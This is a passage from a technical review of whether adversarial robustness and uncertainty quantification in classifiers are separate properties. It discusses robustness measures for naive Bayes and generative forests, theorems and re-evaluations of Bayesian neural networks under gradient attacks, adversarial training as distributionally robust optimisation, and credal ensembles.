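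| Adult income | 0.9295 | 0.7690 | 0.9295 | 0.9066 | 0.9295 |
| Heart scans | 0.9458 | 0.5738 | 0.9457 | 0.8915 | 0.9458 |
| Healthy ageing poll | 0.4962 | 0.5159 | 0.4913 | 0.5021 | 0.4917 |

Entropy beat local robustness on eight of the 14 datasets and lost on the other six, and it beat global robustness on eleven. Combining entropy with global robustness beat either measure alone on eight datasets, but combining it with local robustness did so on only four. The abstract's claim that the hybrid approach outperforms both kinds of measure is too strong for these results. Some of the gains are also tiny (0.0001 on one dataset) and could easily come from the random split.

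A useful gain may raise the area only slightly, though. On the breast cancer data, the combined order raises the area by only 0.001 over entropy alone, but a user who rejects the least reliable 10% of predictions would be left with fewer than half as many errors.

The case for separateness depends on the uncertainty measure. When Detavernier and De Bock used mutual information, the standard epistemic measure, the combination of robustness and uncertainty beat both of its components on only four datasets with global robustness and three with local robustness. They acknowledge no clear winner between the combination and uncertainty alone. If robustness adds less to an epistemic measure than to entropy, perhaps it was partly supplying the epistemic information that entropy lacks. But mutual information was often the weaker measure to begin with, so it could also have pulled the combination down.

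The follow-up by Detavernier and De Bock (2026), *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification*, added generative forests, a probabilistic relative of random forests. With these models, local robustness had the largest area on seven of 14 datasets when compared with global robustness and six uncertainty measures. Combining it with predictive entropy beat both components on only two datasets, because the chosen weight was nearly always 0 or 1, which made the combination identical to one of them. The best weight in hindsight was usually between 0 and 1, so the two measures may still complement each other even though the selection method rarely chose such a weight.

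### Is this just epistemic uncertainty?

One objection to separating the two properties is that if a small change to a model would flip its prediction, and nobody knows which version of the model is right, the uncertainty seems epistemic. Deep ensembles are already a way to look for such flips. *Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (2023) describes a more direct way to estimate epistemic uncertainty, which is to search for "adversarial models", alternative models that the training data leave plausible and that contribute heavily to the uncertainty about a prediction.

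Detavernier and De Bock argue that the amount of uncertainty present and the amount a prediction could withstand are different quantities. Similarly, the weight of a lorry on a bridge is a different quantity from the bridge's weight limit, though you need both to know whether the bridge will hold.

I think robustness and epistemic uncertainty are separate by definition, and the effect of extra data shows the difference most clearly. Suppose one naive Bayes classifier learns from 50 examples and another from 5,000 with exactly the same proportions. Without smoothing, they learn the same probabilities, so every prediction is equally robust in both. Yet the larger dataset should leave much less epistemic uncertainty, and the members of an ensemble trained on resampled versions of it would disagree less. Robustness therefore can't be a measure of epistemic uncertainty, because it stays the same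 in this example when the data grow a hundredfold.

Robustness can still be a good way to rank predictions. Lassance and De Bock (2026), in *Robustness Quantification for Discriminative Models*, point out that if the distance between the learned and the true distribution is smaller than a prediction's robustness, the true distribution would give the same prediction. That distance is unknown, but it is the same for all of a model's predictions, so the most robust ones are guaranteed to stay the same over the widest range of possible distances.

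This should help most when the training data differ from the data the model is used on, since resampling the training data can't reveal the difference. The experiments support this. In the 2025 tests on artificial data, the uncertainty measures deteriorated more than the robustness measures as training sets shrank and the shift between training and test data grew. In the follow-up, Detavernier and De Bock trained naive Bayes classifiers on 50 examples and corrupted a fifth of the feature values. Local robustness had the largest area on nine of 14 datasets, up from six under normal conditions.

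However, the measures overlap more than the definitions do. The global gap Δ is the difference between the top two class probabilities, multiplied by the probability of the features. That feature probability is low for unusual inputs, which is roughly what one wants from an epistemic measure. Detavernier and De Bock accept that a single measure can be interpreted as measuring both uncertainty and robustness.

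The overlap is greatest for discriminative models, which learn only the probability of each class given the input. Most neural network classifiers are of this kind. Lassance and De Bock derive a robustness measure for them from the two highest class probabilities:

$$r = \frac{p_1 - p_2}{p_1}$$

With two classes, $p_2 = 1 - p_1$, so $r = 2 - 1/p_1$, which rises whenever $p_1$ does. Ranking by robustness is then identical to ranking by confidence. With more classes, the rankings can differ. A prediction with a top probability of 0.5 and a runner-up at 0.4 has a robustness of 0.2, while one with a top probability of 0.4 and six rivals at 0.1 each has a robustness of 0.75. But the measure is computed from the softmax output alone, so errors in that output affect it too. Lassance and De Bock warn that it may favour over-confident predictions and recommend calibrating the model first.

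None of these measures is very informative about adversarial examples. The pattern-reading classifier above has r = 0.99 on photographs with a white border, close to the maximum of 1, even though an attacker can flip all its answers. The studies also used tables of features with naive Bayes classifiers or tree-based models, and Detavernier and De Bock leave image classification to future work. The studies therefore give only indirect support to the claim that adversarial robustness and uncertainty are separate in neural networks.

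The latest comparison doesn't favour either kind of measure. Detavernier and De Bock (2026), in *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, tried two other ways of perturbing the model on 11 datasets. For generative forests, the best robustness measure had an average area of 0.880, compared with 0.877 for mutual information. But on the 10% of cases ranked most reliable, mutual information gave the highest accuracy, 91.7% compared with 90.5% for the best robustness measure. Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure, though their robustness measures have the practical advantage of not requiring an ensemble.

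### What would count against separateness

The constructed classifiers rule out a strict logical link between robustness and uncertainty, so evidence of a link in practice has to come from trained models. One useful test would be whether, among networks of equal accuracy, the distance to the nearest adversarial example predicts errors as well as the best epistemic measure does. If it did, and combining the two added nothing on new data, there would be little practical reason to treat them as separate. The weak results for combinations with mutual information point slightly in this direction, although they concern perturbations of the model rather than of its input.

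Experiments that change one property and measure the other would be more informative than correlations. It would be hard to argue that the two properties are separate if making networks more robust consistently improved their uncertainty estimates, if larger gains in robustness brought larger improvements, and if changes in accuracy could not explain those improvements. It would be even harder if improving the estimates also consistently made networks more robust.

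Calibration can be improved in practice without changing robustness. Temperature scaling can greatly reduce calibration error, but it never changes the predicted class, so every adversarial example that worked before still works and robust accuracy stays the same. How well uncertainty estimates rank errors and respond to unfamiliar inputs could still be more closely tied to robustness.

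## The case that good epistemic uncertainty would itself give robustness

If Smith and Gal are right that adversarial examples lie away from natural data, a model whose epistemic uncertainty rose there might not need adversarial training. Theorems along these lines exist for idealised Bayesian neural networks. But real Bayesian networks are about as easy to attack as ordinary ones, so the dispute is largely about whether a real network can meet the theorems' conditions.

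### A model with no confident mistakes

The theorem closest to this reasoning is in Gal and Smith's *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018), which counts an input as adversarial only if the model is confident about it. With two classes, the model is confident when it gives one class a probability above 1 − τ, where τ is a small number such as 0.1. An adversarial example is then either a slightly changed input that moves the model from one confident answer to the other, or a "garbage" input far from the training data that still gets a confident answer. If an attacker alters a photograph of a cat so that the model predicts "dog" with 60% probability, the altered photograph doesn't count, although it would lower robust accuracy.

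The proof needs two conditions. One is invariance: the model's output must stay the same under every change that leaves the label probabilities alone, such as shifting a photograph slightly to the left. The proof can then treat all such copies of the training examples as further training examples, possibly infinitely many. An "idealised" network gives the right class of each of these inputs a probability of exactly 1, and its Bayesian version averages many such networks. (No input may have both labels.)

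The other condition is that uncertainty rises away from the data. Because the model's output is continuous, each training example sits in a ball of inputs that all get the same confident answer. Outside all these balls, the mutual information I must exceed H(τ), the entropy of a prediction with probabilities τ and 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, H(τ) is 0.325 nats.

The theorem follows quickly. An input inside a ball gets the same confident answer as the training example at its centre, so it isn't adversarial. For an input outside the balls, let p be the probability of one class. Mutual information never exceeds predictive entropy, so

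$$H[p] \;\ge\; I \;>\; H(\tau) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \tau < p < 1-\tau$$

The model is not confident in either class, so this input isn't adversarial either.

Gal and Smith show why both conditions matter with a dataset of two concentric spheres, one for each class. A Bayesian network without rotational invariance has no adversarial examples, but it is too uncertain to classify almost any point on the spheres because it has trained on only a few of them. An ordinary network with rotational invariance can classify both spheres correctly after training on one point from each, but it can be confidently wrong at other distances from the centre. Only a Bayesian network with rotational invariance classifies both spheres correctly without being confidently wrong elsewhere.

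The uncertainty condition assumes much of the conclusion, since it requires a model to have low confidence wherever the training data don't settle the answer. Gal and Smith acknowledge that they don't prove such a model exists. The theorem also sets no minimum size for the balls. If they are smaller than the perturbation budget, an attacker can push any photograph into the region where the model declines to answer. The model would then make no confident mistakes, but its robust accuracy could be zero.

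To test the idea, Gal and Smith used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which samples weights from the posterior, the distribution over weights given the training data. HMC's samples become exact if it runs long enough, but it is too slow for large networks. They generated 5,000 images of the digits 0, 1 and 4 from a model that gives each image a known probability density. Attacks on an ordinary network moved images to lower densities, though the digits still looked normal. The mutual information of an HMC network closely tracked this density.

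They then attacked both kinds of network. With a budget of 0.1 (pixel values run from 0 to 1), the attack changed 14% of the HMC network's answers and 52% of the ordinary network's. With a budget of 0.2, the figures were 32% and 97%. Random noise at the same two sizes changed 10% and 23% of the HMC network's answers, so the attack did only slightly better than noise. But the attack computed each gradient from a single new sample of the weights, which makes it fairly weak against an averaged prediction.

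Monte Carlo dropout did worse. Its uncertainty had "holes", regions far from the training data where mutual information fell to about zero while HMC's stayed high. In these holes, Gal and Smith found garbage images that the dropout network classified with over 90% probability. Combining several dropout networks covered some of the holes.

They argue that real networks fail the uncertainty condition. Convolutional networks, the standard type for images, are usually confident on new natural images, which suggests that they are invariant enough. But with practical inference methods, uncertainty doesn't rise fast enough as inputs move away from the data.

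### Cancelling the attacker's gradients

Another theorem does not rely on the model declining to answer. Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, prove that in a certain limit the average gradient of the loss over the posterior is zero at almost every natural input:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w\mid D)}\big[\nabla_x L(x, w)\big] = 0$$

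Here w stands for the network's weights and D for the training data. An attack that follows this gradient has no direction to move in.

The proof assumes that natural inputs lie on a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space of all possible inputs. With unlimited data and an extremely wide network, every network in the posterior fits the data perfectly, so the loss is constant along the surface and any gradient of the loss with respect to the input must be perpendicular to it. For each network with such a gradient, there is another that gives the same outputs on all natural inputs but has the opposite gradient. If the prior (the distribution over weights before training) gives both networks the same probability, they get equal weight in the average over the posterior, and their gradients cancel.

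Suppose each input has two measurements, and the second is always 0 in natural data. One network's loss has a slope of 3 with respect to the second measurement, and another's has a slope of -3. An attacker could exploit either network alone by changing that measurement, but the average of the two slopes is 0.

Carbone and colleagues say that this limit is "never realised in practice" and that they have no rigorous way to tell how close a network is to it. Even a tiny remaining gradient can be enough for an attacker, because a one-step attack uses only the gradient's sign. The theorem also covers only the natural inputs themselves, not a search that starts from a random point nearby. A zero gradient at one point doesn't rule out an adversarial example elsewhere within the perturbation budget.

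The experiments seemed to support the theorem anyway. On 500 MNIST images with a budget of 0.1, an HMC network had a robust accuracy of 96% under a one-step attack and 97% under an iterative one. Random perturbations of the same size reduced it to 85%. Carbone and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished. We would also expect this result from a faulty attack, since a working attack should find perturbations at least as harmful as random noise.

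An extended version, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), reports that Bayesian networks also resisted gradient-free attacks better than ordinary networks.

### Re-evaluation with stronger attacks

*Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) examined the published code behind several such claims and found errors that had weakened the attacks, including three in the code of Carbone and colleagues.

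The code applied the softmax twice. A Bayesian neural network averages probabilities, so its output has already gone through a softmax, but standard attack software is written for logits and applies another. With ten classes, this turns a prediction of 100% into one of 23%. The loss then stays between 1.46 and 2.46 however wrong the answer is, so the attack has a much weaker signal to follow.

The code also averaged the gradients of the individual networks' losses. The user receives the averaged prediction, so a strong attack should follow the gradient of that prediction's loss. In the theorem's limit, the two gradients are the same at natural inputs because all the networks agree there, but they can differ in real networks. Finally, very large logits caused numerical overflow, which set the gradients to zero for many images, so at least some of the vanishing gradients were not due to Bayesian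 averaging.

With these errors fixed, an HMC network on MNIST had a robust accuracy of 11.6% under the one-step attack and 2.2% under a 40-step attack. These figures are not directly comparable with the original 96% and 97%, because Feng and colleagues used a budget of 0.3, three times the original. They also found faults in other work, including Smith and Gal's detection experiments.

Their own evaluation is better evidence, because it compares Bayesian and ordinary networks under the same attacks. Besides HMC and dropout, it includes two kinds of variational inference, which fits a simpler distribution to the posterior over either the weights or the functions they produce. The table gives robust accuracy for a small convolutional network on MNIST (budget 0.3) and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 (budget 8/255). Every method classified at least 99% of clean images correctly on MNIST and at least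 93% on CIFAR-10.

| Method | MNIST, one step | MNIST, 40 steps | CIFAR-10, one step | CIFAR-10, 40 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 21.4% | 0.6% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 10.2% | 0.5% | 26.5% | 4.2% |
| Variational, weights | 2.6% | 0.6% | 37.2% | 5.3% |
| Variational, functions | 41.9% | 0.6% | 43.9% | 5.2% |
| Ordinary network | 37.2% | 1.1% | 24.0% | 4.7% |

Under the 40-step attack, no Bayesian method was meaningfully better than an ordinary network. Feng and colleagues saw no marked advantage at smaller budgets either, though those results varied a lot with random seeds and training settings. Uncertainty didn't make up for the lost accuracy. For most methods, attacked images had lower uncertainty than clean ones even when the attack targeted only accuracy, which is the opposite of what Gal and Smith's condition requires.

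The one-step columns show how a weak attack can overstate robustness. On CIFAR-10, function-space inference seems to give 20 points more robust accuracy than ordinary training under the one-step attack, but the gain nearly disappears with 40 steps. *Bayesian Low-Rank LeArning (Bella)* (2024), which proposes a more efficient kind of Bayesian network, bases its claim of better robustness on the one-step attack, so that claim needs testing with a stronger attack.

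*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (2025) accepts the negative result, citing it as showing that Bayesian methods do not guarantee robustness. The older view persists in the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025), which lists robustness among the reasons to estimate uncertainty. The thesis shows two photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies with confidences of 87% and 95%. An uncertainty-aware network also misclassifies them, but with confidences of 33% and 4%. The photographs come from ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered images that its creators selected because a ResNet-50 got them wrong. Nobody searched for images that would mislead the uncertainty-aware network, so the comparison reveals little about attacks on it.

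### Adding adversarial training to Bayesian networks

If Bayesian networks are not robust on their own, an obvious remedy is to train them adversarially. Liu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adv-BNN*, put the worst-case search inside variational inference. Their method looks for a distribution q over weights that maximises

$$\sum_i \min_{\|\delta_i\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{w \sim q}\big[\log p(y_i \mid x_i + \delta_i, w)\big] \;-\; \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

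The first term rewards a high probability for the right label at the worst perturbation, and the second penalises distributions far from the prior. Liu and colleagues reported a 14% improvement in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 over ordinary adversarial training.

Zimmermann (2019), in *Comment on Adv-BNN*, found that the improvement depended on a weak attack. Liu and colleagues, like Gal and Smith, had drawn one new set of weights for each gradient. On STL-10, a set of photographs in ten classes, Adv-BNN's robust accuracy was 37.6% under this attack but fell to 30.3% when Zimmermann averaged gradients over many sets of weights. An ordinary network with adversarial training reached 30.6%. Retraining Adv-BNN against the stronger attack raised its robust accuracy to 31.2%, which Zimmermann thought might not be a significant gain. He did not test CIFAR-10, and his attack may not have been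 the strongest available because it averaged gradients rather than predictions.

A more serious concern for epistemic uncertainty is that the sampled networks can become nearly identical during adversarial training. Feng and colleagues cite later work that raised this problem and proposed an extra training term to prevent it. If the sampled networks' predictions stop differing, mutual information goes to zero whether or not the network has learned anything about the regions between and beyond its training examples.

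Feng and colleagues also object that these methods aren't really Bayesian. Adversarial examples depend on the model under attack, so when they replace the training data, q no longer approximates the posterior given the original data.

The most direct answer to this objection comes from Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness*. They include the attacker in the probability model. An attacker turns a clean input x into an altered input x′ with probability p(x′ | x, w), and the probability of label y becomes an average over the possible alterations:

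$$p(y \mid x, w) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim p(x' \mid x, w)}\big[p(y \mid x', w)\big]$$

Under this assumption about the attacker, Bayes' rule gives a proper posterior. Standard adversarial training is the special case in which the attacker always makes one particular change and a single setting of the weights replaces the posterior. Arce and colleagues also prove that an earlier method, Bayesian Adversarial Learning, has no valid joint posterior.

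They tested networks on MNIST with an ℓ2 budget of 2. Under a 50-step attack, an undefended Bayesian network's accuracy fell from 96% to 6%. The best adversarially trained version, trained on a mixture of attacks, reached 97% on clean images and 70% under attack. Conventional adversarial training reached 14% under attack. But that baseline was trained on one-step attacks, which are weaker than the iterative search of Mądry and colleagues, so the comparison probably overstates the Bayesian method's advantage.

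The logarithmic losses from the same experiment are more informative about uncertainty. A ten-class model that gives every class 10% has a loss of 2.30. The undefended Bayesian network's loss under attack was 16.3, so it was wrong with extreme confidence. The best adversarially trained version had an accuracy of 70%, but its loss of 2.88 was worse than that of a uniform guess, so some of its remaining errors must have been very confident. Adversarial training made this network much more robust but did not give it reliable uncertainty about the inputs it still got wrong.

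Other recent work combines the two ideas in more limited ways. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) derives robust posteriors and bounds on their error, but mainly for linear models. *S2O* (2026) extends adversarial training with information about how weights vary together and reports better robustness, though it doesn't use a full Bayesian network. *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026), on dividing images into objects, trains a Bayesian component on clean and adversarial images and adds a loss that penalises confident errors and needless uncertainty on the adversarial ones. It treats realistic uncertainty under attack as a training goal, whereas the original idea was that such uncertainty would itself give robustness.

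### Do the failures refute the theorems?

The attacks on real networks don't refute either theorem, because both are conditional. A confident adversarial example shows only that the network fails Gal and Smith's conditions. Feng and colleagues say they dispute Carbone and colleagues' experiments, not their theoretical analysis. But the conditions also make the theorems hard to test, because any failure can count as evidence that the network was not ideal enough.

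A stronger and more testable claim is that networks become more robust as inference gets closer to the ideal. The accuracy results do not support this. HMC, the most faithful method that Feng and colleagues tried, had a robust accuracy of 0.6% on MNIST, no better than dropout's. The uncertainty estimates give the claim some support, because they held up better under attack with HMC than with the approximate methods. The HMC network had only about 100,000 weights, and nobody knows how a much larger one would behave.

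HMC's failure also casts doubt on Gal and Smith's conclusion that better inference is mainly what's needed. Even an exact posterior depends on the model and its prior. If all the plausible functions give confident predictions beyond the data, like the earlier curve that reaches 99.995% far outside its training range, averaging them won't produce uncertainty there. Gal and Smith themselves note that the uncertainty condition depends on the architecture.

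Gaussian processes, which correspond to infinitely wide Bayesian networks, are more promising candidates for nearly meeting the conditions. With suitable settings, their uncertainty rises with distance from the training data. *Adversarial Vulnerability Bounds for Gaussian Process Classification* (2019) found that a Gaussian process classifier could be both accurate and provably robust. But Feng and colleagues point to earlier work that successfully attacked both the accuracy and the uncertainty of such a classifier. Gaussian processes also perform worse than neural networks on images.

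## Adversarial training as a worst case over distributions

Bayesian methods represent ignorance as a probability distribution over models. One can also do without such probabilities by considering every data distribution that might be the real one and choosing the model whose worst performance across them is best. Adversarial training is mathematically such a procedure, which is the main reason to regard it as a form of uncertainty quantification. It is less clear whether the uncertainty it guards against is epistemic.

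### Ambiguity sets

An ambiguity set $\mathcal{U}$ is a collection of alternative probability distributions for the data. Distributionally robust optimisation looks for the weights θ with the lowest worst-case average loss over the set:

$$\min_\theta\; \sup_{Q \in \mathcal{U}}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[L(\theta, x, y)\big]$$

Ordinary training is the special case in which the set has only one member, the distribution that gives every training example the same probability.

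*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) connects the method to the Ellsberg paradox. Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mix, even though the unknown mix could offer equal or better odds. This uncertainty is epistemic because drawing more balls would reveal the mix. An ambiguity set seems a natural way to represent it, though that depends on how the set is chosen.

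A divergence set contains distributions whose probabilities differ only slightly from those of a reference distribution, usually the data distribution. A Wasserstein set contains distributions reachable by moving the reference distribution's probability a short distance, for instance from one image to a similar one.

### Moving every example by at most ε

There are several Wasserstein distances, depending on how one adds up the movement. The Wasserstein distance of infinite order, $W_\infty$, counts only the longest move. A distribution Q is within ε of the training data $\hat P$ if one can turn $\hat P$ into Q without moving any probability further than ε. Kuhn and colleagues prove that the worst case over this set is the adversarial loss:

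$$\sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big] \;=\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The right-hand side is what adversarial training minimises.

Suppose there are two training photographs, each with probability ½, and the highest loss within the budget is 0.9 around one and 0.4 around the other. Moving both photographs to these worst points gives a distribution in the set with an average loss of 0.65. No distribution in the set can have a higher average, because each half of the probability has to stay within ε of its photograph, where the loss is at most 0.9 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The same reasoning works for any number of examples. It also works for continuous distributions if the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are, and the loss is continuous.

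In classification, the attacker cannot change the labels. *Adversarial flows* (2024) enforces this with a transport distance that becomes infinite if any probability moves between labels, and proves that the equivalence still holds. Kuhn and colleagues credit the equivalence to Gao and co-authors, while *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) credits Staib and Jegelka as well as Zhu and co-authors. According to *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025), later work extended the framework to TRADES and MART, two popular variants of adversarial training.

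In practice, adversarial training minimises something slightly lower than this worst case, because its search can miss the exact maximum.

### A price on movement, and a guarantee

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed budget with a price γ. The attacker can move an input x to any x′ but pays for the squared distance:

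$$\phi_\gamma(\theta; x, y) = \sup_{x'}\Big\{L(\theta, x', y) - \gamma\,\|x'-x\|_2^2\Big\}$$

Suppose γ is 10, and the loss rises with a slope of 2 near one example and 0.4 near another. The attacker's best move is the slope divided by 2γ, which is 0.1 for the first example and 0.02 for the second. This raises the losses by 0.2 and 0.008, and the penalty offsets half of each gain. The penalty leads the attacker to move the first example farther because its loss is easier to raise, whereas under a fixed budget the attacker would move both equally far.

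Averaging $\phi_\gamma$ over the data is equivalent to a worst case over distributions with the same price on movement. The corresponding Wasserstein distance, $W_c$, measures the average squared distance instead of the longest move. For a set of radius r around any distribution P,

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;=\; \inf_{\gamma\ge 0}\Big\{\gamma r + \mathbb{E}_P[\phi_\gamma]\Big\}$$

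The penalty also makes the attacker's problem easier to solve. Finding the exact worst perturbation is NP-hard for networks with ReLU units, a common type whose output has kinks, so no known method is both efficient and always successful. But if the loss is smooth and γ is large enough, the penalty's curvature outweighs any upward curvature in the loss. The loss minus the penalty then has a single peak, which ordinary gradient steps can find.

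Sinha and colleagues also prove a guarantee about data the network hasn't seen. Let $P_0$ be the true distribution and $\hat P_n$ the distribution of n training examples. With probability at least $1-e^{-t}$, the following holds for all weights, radii and prices at once:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P_0)\le r}\mathbb{E}_Q[L] \;\le\; \gamma r + \mathbb{E}_{\hat P_n}[\phi_\gamma] + e_n(t)$$

The last term, $e_n(t)$, accounts for sampling error and shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The bound therefore holds for the true distribution and every distribution within $r$ of it.

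Sinha and colleagues warn that the guaranteed bound may be too large for security-critical uses, because its sampling term grows with the complexity of the network. They left that term out when they plotted the bound against measured losses, and the bound was then almost tight near the level of robustness reached in training. On MNIST, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training images. The network matched or beat other adversarially trained networks under small attacks but did worse under large ones. Protecting against large attacks requires a small γ, and the search for the worst perturbation is then no more reliable than in ordinary adversarial training.

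### When the worst case is a confidence limit

The best support for reading a worst case as uncertainty comes from Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*. They use divergence sets. One simple divergence is the average squared relative change in the examples' weights. If n examples start with weight 1/n each and end with weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$, it equals

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n (n p_i - 1)^2$$

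The ambiguity set contains all reweightings with D at most ρ/n, so it shrinks as the sample grows. For examples with losses $\ell_i$, mean loss $\bar\ell$ and standard deviation s, the worst mean is

$$\sup_{D \le \rho/n} \sum_i p_i \ell_i \;\approx\; \bar\ell + \sqrt{\frac{\rho}{n}}\; s$$

This is the usual formula for the upper end of a confidence interval. Setting ρ to 1.645², or about 2.71, gives a one-sided 95% limit.

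Suppose a classifier makes 10 mistakes on 100 test images, each with a loss of 1. The mean loss is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.30, so the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate is 0.10 + 1.645 × 0.30/10, or about 0.149. The worst distribution raises the weight of each mistake from 1% to 1.49% and lowers that of each correct answer to about 0.95%. Over many fresh samples of 100 images, roughly 95% of the limits would be above the true error rate. With 10,000 images and the same share of mistakes, the limit would be 0.105.

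So here the worst case over distributions measures the uncertainty that comes from having a limited sample. The 95% is exact only in the limit of unlimited data. Duchi and colleagues extend the result from a fixed model to the lowest loss that any model in a given class can achieve, under conditions that include a loss that varies regularly with the model's parameters. They keep the class fixed while the sample grows, so the result may be a poor guide to networks with far more weights than training examples.

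### The budget does not shrink

The budget in adversarial training does not depend on sample size in this way. It represents what an attacker can do, so a researcher who chooses 8/255 for 500 images would normally choose the same budget for 50,000.

In *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, Kim and Kwon (2026) hold the budget ε fixed and prove central limit theorems for how the lowest achievable adversarial loss on n examples varies from sample to sample. Their setting is idealised because they optimise over all possible classifiers instead of the weights of one network. As n grows, the best classifier and the best attack on the sample approach those for the true distribution at the same ε. More data therefore shrinks the sampling error towards zero without changing ε, so ε can't be a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

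Adversarial training can reasonably keep its budget fixed as the dataset grows, because collecting more photographs doesn't weaken the attacker. But the resulting worst case only accounts for attacks, so a network trained on 500 images needs an additional allowance for what those images leave uncertain.

If the Wasserstein radius shrinks as the sample grows, Kuhn and colleagues note that the problem eventually reduces to ordinary training on the true distribution. But the guarantees that Duchi and colleagues cite for Wasserstein sets improve only at the rate $n^{-1/d}$ for n samples of d-dimensional data. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so halving the radius at that rate would take $2^{3072}$ times as much data. Real images probably vary in far fewer ways, so this figure is too pessimistic, but it suggests that a radius large enough to cover sampling error would be very different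 from the perturbation budgets in use.

### Ambiguity sets from Bayesian posteriors

Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas (2024), in *Decision Making under the Exponential Family*, make the ambiguity set depend on the data through a Bayesian posterior. They measure distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. One of their sets contains every distribution Q within r of the posterior's averaged prediction. The other measures the divergence from each model $P_w$ separately and then averages over the posterior:

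$$\mathcal{U} = \Big\{Q:\; \mathbb{E}_{w\sim p(w\mid D)}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_w)\big] \le r\Big\}$$

For a large family of standard distributions, including the normal and the exponential, this average splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w}\big[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_w)\big] = \mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{\hat w}) + G$$

Here $P_{\hat w}$ is a single central model, and G reflects how spread out the posterior is. For a normal distribution with known variance and a flat prior on its mean, G is 1/(2n) after n observations. The smallest radius that includes the true distribution in the set is 1/n on average, which is 0.1 after 10 observations and 0.001 after 1,000. The sets of Duchi and colleagues shrink at the same rate, so an ambiguity set can be designed to measure how much data is missing.

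However, the smallest sufficient radius depends on the true distribution, so a user has to estimate it. In one experiment, Dellaporta and colleagues instead tried 24 fixed values between 0.001 and 1. With a fixed radius, the set never shrinks to a single distribution, even with unlimited data, so the approach meets the objection about sample size only when the radius depends on n.

The experiments concern business decisions instead of classifiers. In one, a shop chooses how much perishable stock to order after seeing 20 days of demand. The new sets gave a better trade-off between the mean and variance of the cost than an earlier Bayesian method with only a few samples from the model, but the advantage often disappeared with 900 samples. In another, on portfolios of 28 stocks, the version that averages divergences did about as well as the earlier method and took roughly a hundredth of a second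 instead of several seconds. Neural networks are outside the family of models for which the split holds.

In *Posterior and Likelihood Sensitivity in Bayesian Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2026) identify the part of a worst case that learning can remove. They allow for errors both in the posterior over a model's parameters and in the likelihood, the distribution of outcomes given those parameters. For small sets of distributions, the worst case is approximately the expected cost plus a separate term for each source of error.

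Suppose the loss is 1 when a coin lands heads and 0 otherwise, with a uniform prior on the probability of heads. The posterior term is proportional to the standard deviation of that probability, which is 0.139 after 5 heads in 10 tosses and 0.016 after 500 in 1,000. The likelihood term is proportional to the standard deviation of a single toss, averaged over the posterior, which rises slightly from 0.48 to about 0.5.

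The ε-ball resembles the likelihood part of this calculation. It allows for future inputs that may differ from the training data, and learning the parameters more precisely doesn't shrink it.

### An average is not doubt about one input

Even a set that shrinks at the right rate gives a single bound for the whole population. The limit of 0.149 in the earlier example is the same whether the next image resembles thousands of training examples or none, so it can't help a user decide which answers to reject. Adversarial training has the same problem because it minimises a worst-case loss averaged over all examples.

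The worst-case loss at an individual input can't be used to estimate uncertainty when the model is in use, because computing it requires the correct label, which is unknown. One can still measure how much the prediction changes within the perturbation budget, but that gives the prediction's robustness, not the chance that it is wrong.

A set of distributions can describe uncertainty about one input if it contains predictions instead of data distributions. A credal set is a convex set of possible probability distributions over the classes for one input. For example, it could contain every distribution that gives "cat" a probability between 60% and 90%. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) argues that such a set should strictly reflect the evidence in the training data, especially when there is little of it.

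Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use worst-case training to produce credal sets. Each member of their ensemble, CreDRO, trains on the highest-loss examples in every batch, and the share of the batch used differs by member. With five members, the shares are 50%, 62.5%, 75%, 87.5% and 100%. Each share corresponds to a different assumption about how far future data may depart from the training data. For a new input, the lowest and highest probabilities that any member gives to each class define the credal set. They measure epistemic uncertainty as the difference between the highest and lowest entropy within that set.

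Wang and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested whether this measure could pick out images from other datasets. On CIFAR-100, an ordinary deep ensemble had an AUROC of 90.6% with mutual information and 91.6% with the credal measure, while CreDRO had 92.5%. On Places365, a set of scene photographs, the three figures were 90.0%, 91.6% and 92.7%. More than half of the improvement on each dataset therefore came from changing the measure, without any worst-case training.

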